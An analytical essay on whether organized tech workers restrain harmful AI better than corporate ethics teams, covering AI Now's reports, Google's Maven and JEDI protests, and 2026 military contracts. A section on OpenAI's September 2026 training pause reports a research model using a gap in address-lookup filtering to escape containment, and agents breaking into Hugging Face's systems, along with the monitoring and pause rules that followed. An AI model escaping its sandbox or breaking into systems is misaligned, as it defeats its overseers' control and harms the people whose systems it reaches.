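# Tech worker organizing as a check on harmful AI

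## What AI Now and its allies claimed about workers and ethics teams

Tech worker organizing is collective action by people who work for technology companies. They press their employer through open letters, walkouts, strikes, unions or refusal of work, which means staying in the job while declining a particular task. Tech workers include research scientists and software engineers, but also warehouse staff, data labellers and contractors. Much of this organizing concerns pay and conditions, as in any industry. Since 2018, though, a good part of it has concerned the companies' products, especially AI products such as image analysis for the military or software for immigration enforcement.

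Some people involved in tech worker organizing argue that pressure from workers and the public restrains harmful AI better than the principles, boards and review teams that companies set up for themselves. The best-known version of this argument comes from the AI Now Institute, which Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded at New York University to study the social effects of AI.

Whittaker knew at first hand how a company handles dissent, and she had a stake in the conclusion that dissent works, because she was a tech worker organizer herself. She signed the institute's 2018 report with two affiliations, AI Now and Google Open Research (Crawford's second affiliation was Microsoft Research). In the same period she was organizing colleagues at Google against the military contract known as Project Maven and in the Google Walkout over sexual harassment. She left the company in 2019. In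 a symposium talk that autumn, published as the AI Now Institute's *The Growing Pushback Against Harmful AI* (2019), she and Crawford traced this kind of organizing to teachers' unions, which had used their collective power to bargain for the common good.

Two activist groups put the case more bluntly. The Tech Workers Coalition, a volunteer network that began in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2014, helps engineers organize together with cafeteria and other service workers at the same companies. Collective Action in Tech keeps a public archive of protests and union drives in the industry and publishes workers' accounts of them. Its maintainers believe "the most effective path to change is workers leveraging their collective strength".

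### The 2018 and 2019 reports

AI Now developed its position in stages. In *AI Now Report 2018*, Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues (2018) noted that companies had published many ethical principles that year. They cited studies in which such commitments had "little measurable effect" on how developers build software unless companies tied them to accountability and workplace practice. They called for external ethics advisory boards, rank-and-file employees on boards of directors, and outside auditors who were free to publish. They also asked companies to protect conscientious objectors, organizers and whistleblowers, so that workers could find out what a project was for and refuse to work on it without retaliation.

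A year later, the *AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2019) made twelve recommendations, two of which would give workers a right to object. Recommendation 6 is that workers should be able to contest exploitative or invasive AI that employers use to manage them, and that unions can help. It mostly concerns low-paid workers, such as warehouse staff whose employer sets their targets by software, or drivers whose pay changes when the company updates an app.

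Recommendation 7 is that tech workers should have the right to know what they are building and to contest unethical or harmful uses of it. A model that recognizes objects from the air can serve disaster relief or weapons targeting, and the engineer who trains it may not know which. Sales staff and executives do know, but they keep the contract confidential. Crawford and colleagues therefore wanted companies to let workers trace where their work goes, who uses it and for what. This recommendation differs from recommendation 6 in whom it helps workers protect. A warehouse worker who contests a productivity target is protecting herself and her colleagues, whereas an engineer who contests a weapons contract is protecting strangers, usually at some risk to her own job.

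In a separate passage, Crawford and colleagues rate public pressure and organized workers above corporate ethics principles as a source of restraint. The Next Web's *AI Now 2019 report slams government use of facial recognition, biased AI* (2019) opened with a summary that credits community groups, workers, journalists and researchers, rather than companies' ethics statements, as "primarily responsible for pressuring tech companies and governments" to put limits on AI.

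This claim is modest. Workers are one of four groups on the list, and the authors add policymakers elsewhere, so they were not claiming that workers alone suffice. Crawford and Whittaker credited other people with many of the victories they listed at the symposium: groups like Media Justice led the campaign for San Francisco's ban on facial recognition, and a civil rights lawyer sued Michigan over a fraud-detection system that had falsely accused more than 40,000 residents. The claim is also about who applied pressure, not how much harm the resulting limits prevented. And it criticizes statements and policies, not staffed teams that can delay a launch. AI Now's own 2018 recommendations had asked for structures roughly like those teams.

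### The argument in four premises

This section reconstructs an argument from claims that different people made in different places. Neither AI Now nor the activist groups set it out formally. "Ethics team" here means any unit, board or review process that a company sets up to judge the ethics or safety of its own products and contracts.

1. Ethics teams cannot stop work that executives want.
2. Companies depend on their workers' labour, skill and knowledge.
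3. By acting together, workers turn that dependence into pressure on management.
4. Workers will use the pressure against harmful AI, and the results will last.

If all four hold, organized workers are a better check on harmful AI than ethics teams are.

Premise 1 is a stronger claim than AI Now made, but the activists' conclusion relies on it. If an ethics team could block a lucrative contract by itself, staff would have much less reason to risk their jobs opposing it.

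Premise 2 is hard to dispute on labour and skill. Its claim about knowledge came up again in 2026, when IPS Journal's *The tech workers building AI are scared of it too* argued that those who build AI "can see risks before regulators, lawmakers or the public can". That is probably true, but members of an ethics team are also employees and see the same risks equally early, so the point supports ethics teams just as much.

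Premise 3 is about leverage, the pressure workers can put on a company by withholding labour, leaving or disclosing what they know. Workers are unlikely to have equal leverage. Crawford and Whittaker pointed out that contract workers make up more than half the staff of many tech companies and lack the full protections of employment. Premise 4 assumes both that workers will use their leverage to prevent harm and that the results will last. Workers might use it for other purposes or disagree about what counts as harmful, and a company that drops a contract in response to protest can sign another one later.

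### Evidence that executives overrule ethics teams

One of the examples in the 2019 report is Google's external ethics council. In March 2019 the company announced a panel of eight outsiders to advise it on questions such as facial recognition. One was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Many employees objected to her positions on transgender rights and immigration. More than 2,500 workers signed a petition for her removal, and Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it.

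This episode is embarrassing for corporate ethics, but it is odd evidence for premise 1, because the council never reviewed a product and so executives never had a recommendation to ignore. If anything, it supports premise 3, since a few thousand employees brought down a body that management had just set up. AI Now had itself recommended external ethics boards only a few months earlier, though it could fairly reply that it had meant boards with some accountability.

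The other example, Microsoft's funding of AnyVision, is more relevant. In late 2018 Microsoft published principles for facial recognition, including a promise not to deploy the technology where it would endanger people's democratic freedoms. In 2019 its venture fund invested in AnyVision, an Israeli facial recognition company. NBC News then reported that the Israeli military was using AnyVision's software to watch Palestinians in the West Bank. Any internal process Microsoft had for applying its principles did not prevent the investment.

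Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate AnyVision. In March 2020 the lawyers concluded that the company did not run the mass surveillance programme that the press had described, though Israel did use its software at border checkpoints. Microsoft still sold its stake and ended its minority investments in facial recognition companies. Most of the pressure had come from journalists and outside campaigners, which fits the broad coalition described in AI Now's report better than an account centred on employees.

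Later cases are stronger evidence against ethics teams. In March 2023 Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in the newsletter Platformer that Microsoft had laid off its entire ethics and society team, whose job was to turn the company's AI principles into product requirements. The team had about 30 people in 2020, but a reorganization in October 2022 left about seven. An executive told them at the time that the company's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which writes its rules, but it removed the people who worked most closely on the products just as it was about to release the riskiest ones.

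Something similar happened at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new "superalignment" team, set up to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders left and the company dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

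No executive at either company had to reject a formal finding. Whoever sets a team's headcount and computing budget can weaken it without arguing about the merits of a product. This seems to be the best support for premise 1, better than anything in the 2019 report, because it would apply even to a team with excellent people and a clear mandate.

However, published cases almost certainly overstate how often ethics teams lose. Layoffs and angry resignations make news, but a review that persuades a product manager to drop a feature leaves nothing for a journalist to find.

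### What ethics teams can do that protesters cannot

A few of the quiet successes have become public. Eric Horvitz, who then ran Microsoft's research labs, said at a conference in April 2018 that the company had given up significant sales on the advice of its internal AI ethics committee, Aether, and had written limits on use into other contracts. He named no customers. Outsiders cannot tell how much money Microsoft gave up, or whether any executive badly wanted those deals. But if his account is right, ethics teams do sometimes stop sales, and this one did so without a petition or walkout over them.

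Timing is a large part of the defence of ethics teams. An ethics team can examine a product before release, while other employees may learn of a contract only after someone has signed it, often from a leak. Skill is another part, because judging whether a model is safe to train further can require reading logs and designing tests, work that an open letter cannot replace. Ethics teams also offer continuity, whereas a protest needs an occasion and people go back to work after a few weeks. Many AI hazards never provide an occasion, because they are things like a gap in a network filter that only a handful of specialists would notice.

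### OpenAI's training pause of September 2026

The most instructive recent case began with a gap in a network filter. The background is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. The company also described a new rule under which its monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

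On paper, this gives staff considerable power. A run stops unless they can show that the alarm was mistaken, so they do not have to prove that the run is dangerous. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers, and acknowledged that the tighter security brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on September 20 a research model that was supposed to be offline found a hole in the filtering of internet address lookups and used it to reach an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and about two and a half more hours passed before staff ended the run manually. OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for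 its most capable models.

Staff could stop the single run, and someone on duty eventually did, well after the half hour that the August rule allowed. Suspending the company's whole frontier programme was a much bigger decision. The closest thing to a published rule for decisions of that size is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company said in August it would revise. Under it, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the result. Executives therefore make the decision on the advice of safety specialists, much as premise 1 would predict.

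OpenAI also controlled when the pause would end. TechSpot reports that before restarting, OpenAI would validate its fixes and complete more adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to break the safeguards. The model that had escaped would not resume training at all. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI set them and judged whether it had met them. They gave no role to an outside body or to employees as a group.

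On September 28, eight days after the escape, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed giving more people the power to stop a run. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A Chinese news report on the proposal, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), lists the reviewers as a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom should be able to veto the run. A head of safety with a veto has more than an advisory role, so if OpenAI honours the arrangement, premise 1 is false there as literally stated. The reviewers are all senior managers, though, and the company can presumably revoke their vetoes. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gave sandboxing, or running models in sealed-off environments, as the safeguard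 for the research stage. Sandboxing addresses the kind of escape that happened on September 20 but doesn't affect who may order a stop.

It is also doubtful that the pause went against what executives wanted. On September 11, nine days before the escape, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that chief executive Sam Altman had talked at a staff meeting about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. The safety team showed that it could detect trouble and act on it, but because Altman was already half persuaded, it did not show that it could prevail against executives who opposed it.

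The same report complicates the contrast between ethics teams and organized workers. Siddiqui writes that Altman changed his tone after employees resigned, former researchers issued public warnings, and the agents' break-ins were disclosed. Resigning and speaking out are forms of leverage, even if nobody coordinated them, though outsiders cannot tell how much they mattered compared with the break-ins. Premise 1 therefore holds only in the weaker form that an ethics team can stop work as long as executives are willing to let it. The case for organized workers then depends on whether they can force a stop when executives are unwilling.

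## How the Google protests of 2018 put pressure on management

Project Maven is the best-known case of tech workers getting executives to give up something they wanted. Google's cloud division pursued the contract eagerly and defended it against objections from its own staff for about three months, then announced that it would not renew the contract. The episode tests whether Google depended on its workers (premise 2) and whether the workers turned that dependence into pressure by acting together (premise 3).

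### The Maven contract and the campaign against it

Maven was a Pentagon programme that used software to analyse video from military drones. Google joined in September 2017 as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, agreeing to supply computer vision that would identify vehicles and other objects in the footage for human analysts to review. The contract ran for 18 months, and Diane Greene, who headed Google's cloud business, told staff that it was worth $9 million.

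Her colleagues had used bigger numbers in private. In emails published in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), a member of the defence sales team wrote that Google would receive $15 million over the 18 months and that the budget would grow to $250 million a year. The salesperson also tied the project to the Pentagon's plan to move its computing to the cloud. She was almost certainly referring to the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, worth up to $10 billion over ten years.

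Google kept its Maven deal quiet, and its agreement with ECS barred press releases without Google's consent. Most staff outside the cloud unit heard of Maven only in February 2018, when questions about it spread on internal message boards. Journalists reported it in March.

In April thousands of employees sent an open letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive. They asked him to cancel Maven and to enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology" (IT-Online, 2018). More than 4,000 people eventually signed, roughly 5% of full-time staff. At a town hall that month Greene apologized for having signed the contract before Google had ethical guidelines for such work. According to Fortune (2018), she promised that Google would take on no similar work until it had those guidelines.

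Google continued the project, and by mid-May about a dozen employees were resigning over it. Gizmodo (2018) judged that the pressure had so far done little to sway the company. Those leaving objected to the drone work, and several also said that executives had stopped listening to staff. Hundreds of academics backed the employees in an open letter, ICRAC's *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*. On May 31 The Intercept published the leaked emails. The next day Greene told cloud staff that the contract would expire in March 2019 with no follow-on contract.

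This was less than the petitioners had asked for, since Google kept working on Maven for another nine months. It was still a real concession, because the Pentagon had put another $100 million into Maven a month after the story broke, which meant more work to bid for, and Google's sales team had been counting on it.

On June 7 Google published its AI Principles. It promised not to build AI for weapons or other technologies whose "principal purpose" is to injure people, for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, or for uses that violate international law and human rights. It also ruled out technologies likely to cause overall harm, and said that where there was a material risk of harm, it would go ahead only if the benefits substantially outweighed the risk.

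The principles left Google free to sell to the military, and it is not obvious that they would have excluded Maven itself. Software that flags objects for an analyst arguably has analysis as its principal purpose, even if the analyst is choosing targets. Peter Asaro, who helped write the academics' letter, objected in Stanford CIS's *Google Backtracks, Says Its AI Will Not Be Used for Weapons* that governments dispute what the international norms on surveillance are. (Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025, as Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, recounts.)

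### Which kinds of leverage reached the executives

In these months, workers and their supporters could put pressure on Google by damaging its reputation, disclosing what it wanted to keep secret, quitting, discouraging recruits or refusing particular tasks. The evidence connecting these tactics to the June decision is uneven.

The evidence that the protests put pressure on management is strongest for reputation. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) excerpts a report in which sources said Greene told staff that Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company. Executives had worried about publicity before anyone protested. In September 2017 Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google Cloud, warned colleagues that the contract would be "red meat to the media". That earlier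 worry makes Greene's explanation more credible, although a manager announcing a concession to angry employees might well exaggerate how much they had achieved.

Outsiders could object to a contract only if they had heard of it, so pressure on Google's reputation depended on disclosure. In an email quoted in Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018), Greene later explained that she had not corrected her $9 million figure sooner because the correction would have leaked and started "another 'press cycle'". So by that spring the fear of leaks was affecting what a senior executive told her own staff. The emails published on May 31 may not have caused the announcement of June 1, because Greene made it at a regular weekly meeting and the executives could have decided days or weeks earlier.

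The link between the resignations and the pressure on management is less direct. If 4,000 people were 5% of the full-time staff, Google had about 80,000 full-time employees and could easily replace the dozen who resigned. Their departures could only have hurt Google through news coverage or as a warning that more would follow. A New York Times report republished by Business Standard described Google as "hoping to head off a rebellion", which suggests that management noticed the warning, but this is the reporters' interpretation of the company's motives.

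There is hardly any evidence that the protests put pressure on management by threatening recruitment. The petitioners had argued that Maven would hurt Google's ability to compete for talent, a sensible argument to make to a company that needed scarce machine learning specialists. The best-known attempt to apply this pressure was a pledge by students, organized at Stanford, to refuse interviews with Google. The Stanford Daily's *Amid drone program controversy, students boycott Google internships* (2018) reports that the pledge had 52 signatures on June 5, four days after Greene's announcement. The pledge therefore cannot have caused the decision.

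The student pledge illustrates why people act jointly. Niloufar Salehi, a doctoral student who was one of the first to sign, had been getting emails from a Google recruiter. She said in Gizmodo's *Students Pledge to Refuse Job Interviews at Google in Protest of Pentagon* that she doubted raising her concerns with the recruiter would help. A group refusal seemed much more effective to her because Google was competing for people with the students' skills. When only one candidate turns down an interview, the recruiter can assume they weren't interested and contact someone else.

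A petition by itself only expresses a view, and the employees who signed this one kept doing their jobs. It began to hurt Google when other people reacted to it, including the customer. Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018) recalls that in April a senior defence official had described the company's internal ambivalence as "baggage" that made it a less attractive partner. A military buyer has reason to worry that a supplier's engineers might walk away halfway through a project, even if none has yet done so.

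It is hard to tell whether withholding labour from Maven itself would have achieved much. Google maintained that it was only providing open-source software, which the military could have kept using without the company's help. But an internal timeline that The Intercept obtained described Google engineers working continually with the military to improve the product, including its user interface. The Pentagon was evidently getting help from those engineers that the open-source software alone did not provide.

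### The air-gap refusal

The clearest case of workers withholding labour concerned a different project, a security feature called an air gap. An air gap physically separates computers, so that one customer's data sits on machines with no connection to anyone else's. Agencies that handle classified information tend to want this, and Google's cloud service did not offer it. Early in 2018, nine influential engineers in the cloud division refused to build it because they did not think Google should be helping the government wage war. Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, heard their objections. One person told Bloomberg that Hölzle then said the feature would be postponed, and another said the group had managed to reduce its scope.

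Such a small group could matter because so much money was at stake. Maven paid Google $15 million over 18 months, or about $10 million a year. JEDI was worth up to $1 billion a year, a hundred times as much, and without an air gap Google might struggle to win parts of it. If Google, a long shot, had a 5% chance of winning the full $10 billion contract, its expected revenue was $500 million. If the missing tool cut that chance to 4%, the refusal cost Google $100 million in expected revenue, more than six times what Maven paid.

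These percentages are invented, and the comparison slightly overstates the nine engineers' leverage relative to the petitioners'. The petitioners threatened more than $15 million, since executives hoped that Maven would grow to $250 million a year. The calculation still shows that the cost of a refusal depends on what the task is needed for, and may have little to do with how many people refuse or how much work they would have done.

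Bloomberg reported that the feature was "not technically very difficult" and that Google could easily have found other people to build it. Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability*, suggest that Hölzle gave way because the company did not want to alienate or circumvent engineers with so much influence. That seems plausible. A manager can reassign one objecting engineer's task with few people noticing, but when nine respected engineers object together, the manager has to assemble another team, whose members will want to know why the first one refused. At a company already arguing about military work, that could easily have led to a second refusal.

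If this is right, premise 2 needs a small amendment. Google depended on the goodwill of engineers in general, rather than on these nine people for a rare skill, and it would have lost some of that goodwill by overriding a well-liked group. This kind of dependence is real but less secure than a monopoly on knowledge, because it shrinks when executives stop caring about goodwill or when engineers become easier to replace.

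It also helped that the engineers could tell what the tool was for. The likely buyers of an air gap are government agencies and financial firms, and Google was openly courting the Pentagon. An engineer training a model to find vehicles in aerial images may not be able to tell what it will be used for, which is why Crawford and colleagues wanted workers to have a right to know. Workers are therefore least able to refuse harmful work when the AI is most general, unless someone tells them who the customer is.

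The effect of the refusal is uncertain. Current and former employees told Bloomberg that it was a catalyst for the larger protests against Maven, which would make it an indirect cause of the June decision. They spoke anonymously, and some may have been friends of the nine who refused. The air gap was not part of the Maven contract, so the refusal did not delay work on the drone software.

In October 2018 Google dropped out of the JEDI competition, days before bids were due. The Spokesman-Review's *Google bows out of Pentagon's $10 billion cloud-computing race* quotes a statement in which Google said that it could not be sure the contract would fit its AI Principles, and that parts of the work fell outside its government certifications. Both reasons have some connection to the protests. The campaign against Maven had led Google to adopt the principles sooner, and an air gap was among the measures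 that would have helped it qualify for sensitive work.

But Google was already behind Amazon and Microsoft on certification, and it had less experience than several rivals with the older systems that large agencies use. Fortune (2018) reported that it also disliked the Pentagon's plan to give the whole contract to a single company. A bidder that expects to lose has an obvious motive to say it is withdrawing on principle. The nine engineers' refusal probably made a weak bid somewhat weaker, but there is little basis for saying it lost Google the $10 billion contract.

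### The Google Walkout

The largest Google protest of 2018 was about the company's handling of sexual misconduct rather than AI. In late October, the New York Times reported that Google had paid Andy Rubin, the creator of its Android software, a $90 million exit package despite a sexual misconduct accusation that the company considered credible. Rubin denied the allegation. On November 1, 20,000 employees in 50 cities walked out, by Fortune's count.

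The organizers' first demand was an end to forced arbitration in cases of harassment and discrimination. Under forced arbitration, employees must take complaints to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The organizers also wanted Google to commit to ending inequity in pay and opportunity, publish a report on sexual harassment, and create a safe and anonymous way to report misconduct. Finally, they wanted the chief diversity officer to answer directly to Pichai and an employee representative to sit on the board.

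A week later Pichai made arbitration optional for individual claims of sexual harassment and assault. He also promised better reporting channels and more information about investigations. In February 2019, after further campaigning, Google ended forced arbitration in all disputes with its employees, but it did not require the staffing firms that supply its contractors to do the same. The organizers did not get the board seat or the change to the diversity officer's position, and Google made no comparable commitment on pay.

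The walkout probably cost Google little revenue, because its search engine and advertising system keep running when staff leave their desks for an afternoon. As with Maven, the pressure on management seems to have come from publicity and the prospect of more damaging action. Logic, a magazine about technology, described the walkout as the labour movement's oldest tactic, in which workers stop production to make management accept their demands, but it is doubtful that this walkout stopped production.

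The walkout shows that Google's staff could organize quickly and in very large numbers, but it isn't evidence that they could restrain an AI product, because none of the demands concerned one. If anything, the turnout suggests that people are easier to mobilize over the treatment of colleagues than over harm to strangers. Five times as many people walked out as had signed the Maven petition, even though walking out is riskier.

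After the Maven decision, the organizers emailed the petition's signers that "we must ensure that we are not cut out of the process" of governing the AI Principles. In November, organizers asked for a seat on the board. Executives changed policies in response to both protests but did not give workers a formal share in later decisions.

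## Whether the gains last, and whether workers should decide

Google's management remained free to take back what it had conceded in 2018. This matters for premise 4, that workers will use their pressure against harmful AI and that the results will last. Google is a good test because it faced nearly the same protest again in 2026. But one company can't show what usually happens, so this section starts with the wider record.

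### What the archive of protests can show

The fullest record of tech worker organizing is Collective Action in Tech's archive. Former tech workers, union organizers and a sociologist built it by searching a news database for articles about the computing industry. They looked for an employment word, such as "worker" or "contract", within 25 words of a word for collective action, such as "petition" or "strike". Most of the articles come from English-language outlets.

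Boag and colleagues divided the 139 entries tagged "ethics", out of roughly 500, into 150 separate actions. Of these, 73 were letters or petitions and 11 were protest strikes. They found no strike by a majority of a company's workforce.

About 50% of the archive's white-collar entries have the ethics tag, compared with about 9% of its blue-collar entries. This gives some support to the first half of premise 4, at least for engineers and office staff, who often organize over something other than their own pay. But the gap probably exaggerates the difference, because journalists are more likely to cover programmers who object to drones than programmers who object to a bonus scheme. Also, a warehouse worker who protests against a dangerous productivity target is contesting harmful AI too, even if her protest appears in the archive under working conditions.

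The share of entries in the archive that record a win is a very poor measure of how often organizing succeeds. The archive lists single actions, so a campaign that sent six letters could appear six times. An article published the day of a petition can't include what the company did a year later, and many articles omit how many people took part. Petitions that no journalist heard about are missing, and those presumably failed more often than the famous ones.

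Starting in December 2016, 2,843 tech workers signed a pledge not to help build a registry of Muslims in the United States, and several large companies made similar commitments. The Trump administration never built one. Boag and colleagues count this as a success, but the administration instead banned travel from several Muslim-majority countries, and it may have preferred that policy anyway. The companies also gave up little by refusing, since they had no registry contract to lose.

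Amazon's staff had a harder time. In June 2018 about 500 of them asked the company to stop selling its facial recognition software to the police. Amazon did not suspend those sales until two years later, during the mass protests over George Floyd's murder, and it made the suspension indefinite in 2021.

Other campaigns of the same period failed. In October 2018, Microsoft employees asked the company not to bid for JEDI, the Pentagon cloud contract, but it bid and won. In February 2019, Microsoft employees demanded that it cancel a $479 million contract to supply the US Army with augmented-reality headsets, and chief executive Satya Nadella refused. That August, the Washington Post reported that more than 200 employees of Palantir, a data analysis company, had written to their chief executive about its software for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Palantir renewed its ICE contract.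 Hundreds of employees at GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software code, also failed to get GitHub to end its contract with ICE, although more than 700 outside developers backed them.

Boag and colleagues think that in 2017 and 2018 a vocal 1–3% of a workforce could sometimes win by creating bad publicity, but that executives then learned they could wait out a few weeks of it. They also borrow the labour organizer Jane McAlevey's rule that the more a concession would hurt the employer, the more power workers need to win it. The rule fits Palantir, whose main business was government work. It fits GitHub less well, because its ICE contract was worth only about $200,000. Perhaps the greater harm would have been the precedent, since GitHub's owner, Microsoft, had larger government contracts to protect.

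### Google in 2018 and 2026

Google returned to military work in stages. By December 2022 it was one of four companies sharing the successor to JEDI, worth up to $9 billion. In February 2025 it removed the promise not to build AI for weapons from its AI Principles. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of the company's AI lab Google DeepMind, co-wrote a post announcing the change and arguing that democracies should lead in AI. The weapons pledge had lasted six years and eight months, which is a real gain, but it ended just as the technology was becoming much more useful to soldiers.

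In April 2026 Google signed a contract that covers classified networks and lets the Pentagon use the company's AI for any lawful purpose. Nolan reports that the contract includes wording that Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but that legal experts doubt this binds the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, reads the contract as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that block lawful uses the government wants.

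Close to 600 Google employees signed an open letter when news of the likely deal leaked, and the total later reached about 1,000. The signatories, who included more than 20 directors, vice presidents and senior researchers, wanted Google to refuse all classified work. According to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*, they objected because classified networks are air-gapped, so harmful uses could occur without employees knowing. AI Now's proposed right for workers to know what they are building would be almost impossible to honour on such networks. Google signed the deal anyway and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

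One of several explanations for the different outcome is that rivals had already signed, so Google no longer stood out. This is somewhat persuasive, because the 2018 protest worked largely through Google's reputation. But Amazon and Microsoft were also willing to do military work in 2018, and Google still dropped Maven.

Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over Maven, gave Beatrice Nolan of Fortune two more explanations: layoffs have weakened the position of staff, and Google has shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. There is better evidence for the second. In 2018 most employees learned of Maven from internal message boards. In 2026 a Google DeepMind researcher told Fortune that many colleagues had heard of neither the contract nor the letter. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who spent two months trying to stop the deal, wrote in Transformer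 that he learned of the signing from a group chat late at night.

The protest also drew a much smaller share of the workforce. Google's parent company has roughly 190,000 employees, so 1,000 signatures represent about 0.5% of them, a tenth of the share that signed in 2018. The closed forums and fear of losing a job may each explain part of the drop. Fewer employees may also have objected to military work, since those who disliked it had had eight years to leave.

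Refusing had also become riskier, because by April the government had already punished Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, for rejecting similar terms. This threat can't be the whole explanation. Google's executives seem to have wanted the work, since the company had dropped its weapons pledge more than a year earlier, when it faced no such threat.

*Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) also bears on whether workers will use their leverage. Turner describes appealing to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, whose departure he thought would be a disaster for the company. Dean and Hassabis had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Dean spoke out and signed a legal brief in support of Anthropic, but the contract went ahead. Hassabis referred Turner to two policy staff, who according to Turner let his proposal lapse. Dean left in August, though he has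 not publicly linked his departure to the contract.

### Anthropic's refusal and the letter that followed

The refusal that drew the year's heaviest penalty came from a chief executive. Anthropic already sold Claude for national security work, under contracts that banned its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its chronology from a court opinion, reports that in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts permit any lawful use. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept, and Amodei refused on February 26. In early March Hegseth formally designated Claude a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

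Employees at Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", on the day of Amodei's refusal. They asked their leaders to stand together and "continue to refuse" the use of their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The Decoder counted about 225 signatures at first, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put the total at nearly 1,000.

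The letter did not keep the companies united. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he shared Anthropic's red lines, and OpenAI then signed its own contract for all lawful uses. Customers boycotted ChatGPT, staff objected, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned. Altman called the deal "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Bullock thinks the resulting contract seems to guarantee that the Pentagon won't use the models for certain kinds of domestic surveillance, a guarantee that Google's contract lacks. OpenAI has published only part of the text, so other clauses may undercut the guarantee. If the guarantee holds, it is a partial win for which employees and customers share the credit.

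AI Now's argument doesn't obviously account for Amodei's role. The published accounts of the dispute describe the decision as his and mention no petition from his own staff, while employees at rival companies were asking their executives to follow his example. This doesn't mean workers were irrelevant. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and the company recruits people who share that concern. Amodei may have expected resignations if he gave in, though this is a guess. On the known facts, an executive's convictions restrained a company more firmly than two large staff letters did, but such a restraint lasts only as long as the executive keeps both the job and the convictions.

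The dispute is still in the courts. On August 27 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, permanently blocked the government's wider measures against Anthropic as unlawful retaliation. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation under a different law. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) was still predicting on November 20 that the court would agree to do so. At Google the contract stands and people keep leaving over it. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, recounts that Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, used sick leave and holiday to stop work the day after the announcement, then resigned in October. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who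 left the same month, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto what the Pentagon does with its AI.

### If one company refuses, another takes the contract

The philosopher Bernard Williams described this objection in 1973 through the story of George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job in chemical weapons research. George opposes such weapons, but if he declines, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more zealously. The argument for accepting is that refusing would leave the world slightly worse.

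Maven has twice lost a supplier and continued with others. Palantir took over work on the programme after Google withdrew, and by 2025 the Pentagon had raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract to about $1.3 billion. Palantir's system came to rely on Anthropic's Claude, but when the Pentagon expelled Anthropic, other developers' models replaced Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that all the Maven work had moved off Anthropic "months ago", as had about 90% of the military's classified AI work overall. Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also reports him saying that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster. Michael had good reason to make the change sound easy, but he was probably right that the programme survived it.

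Williams replied that George is responsible for what he does in a way that he isn't for what others do, and that a moral theory that ignores this undermines his integrity. This may well justify an engineer in resigning, but it doesn't support the claim that organized workers restrain harmful AI, which is about outcomes.

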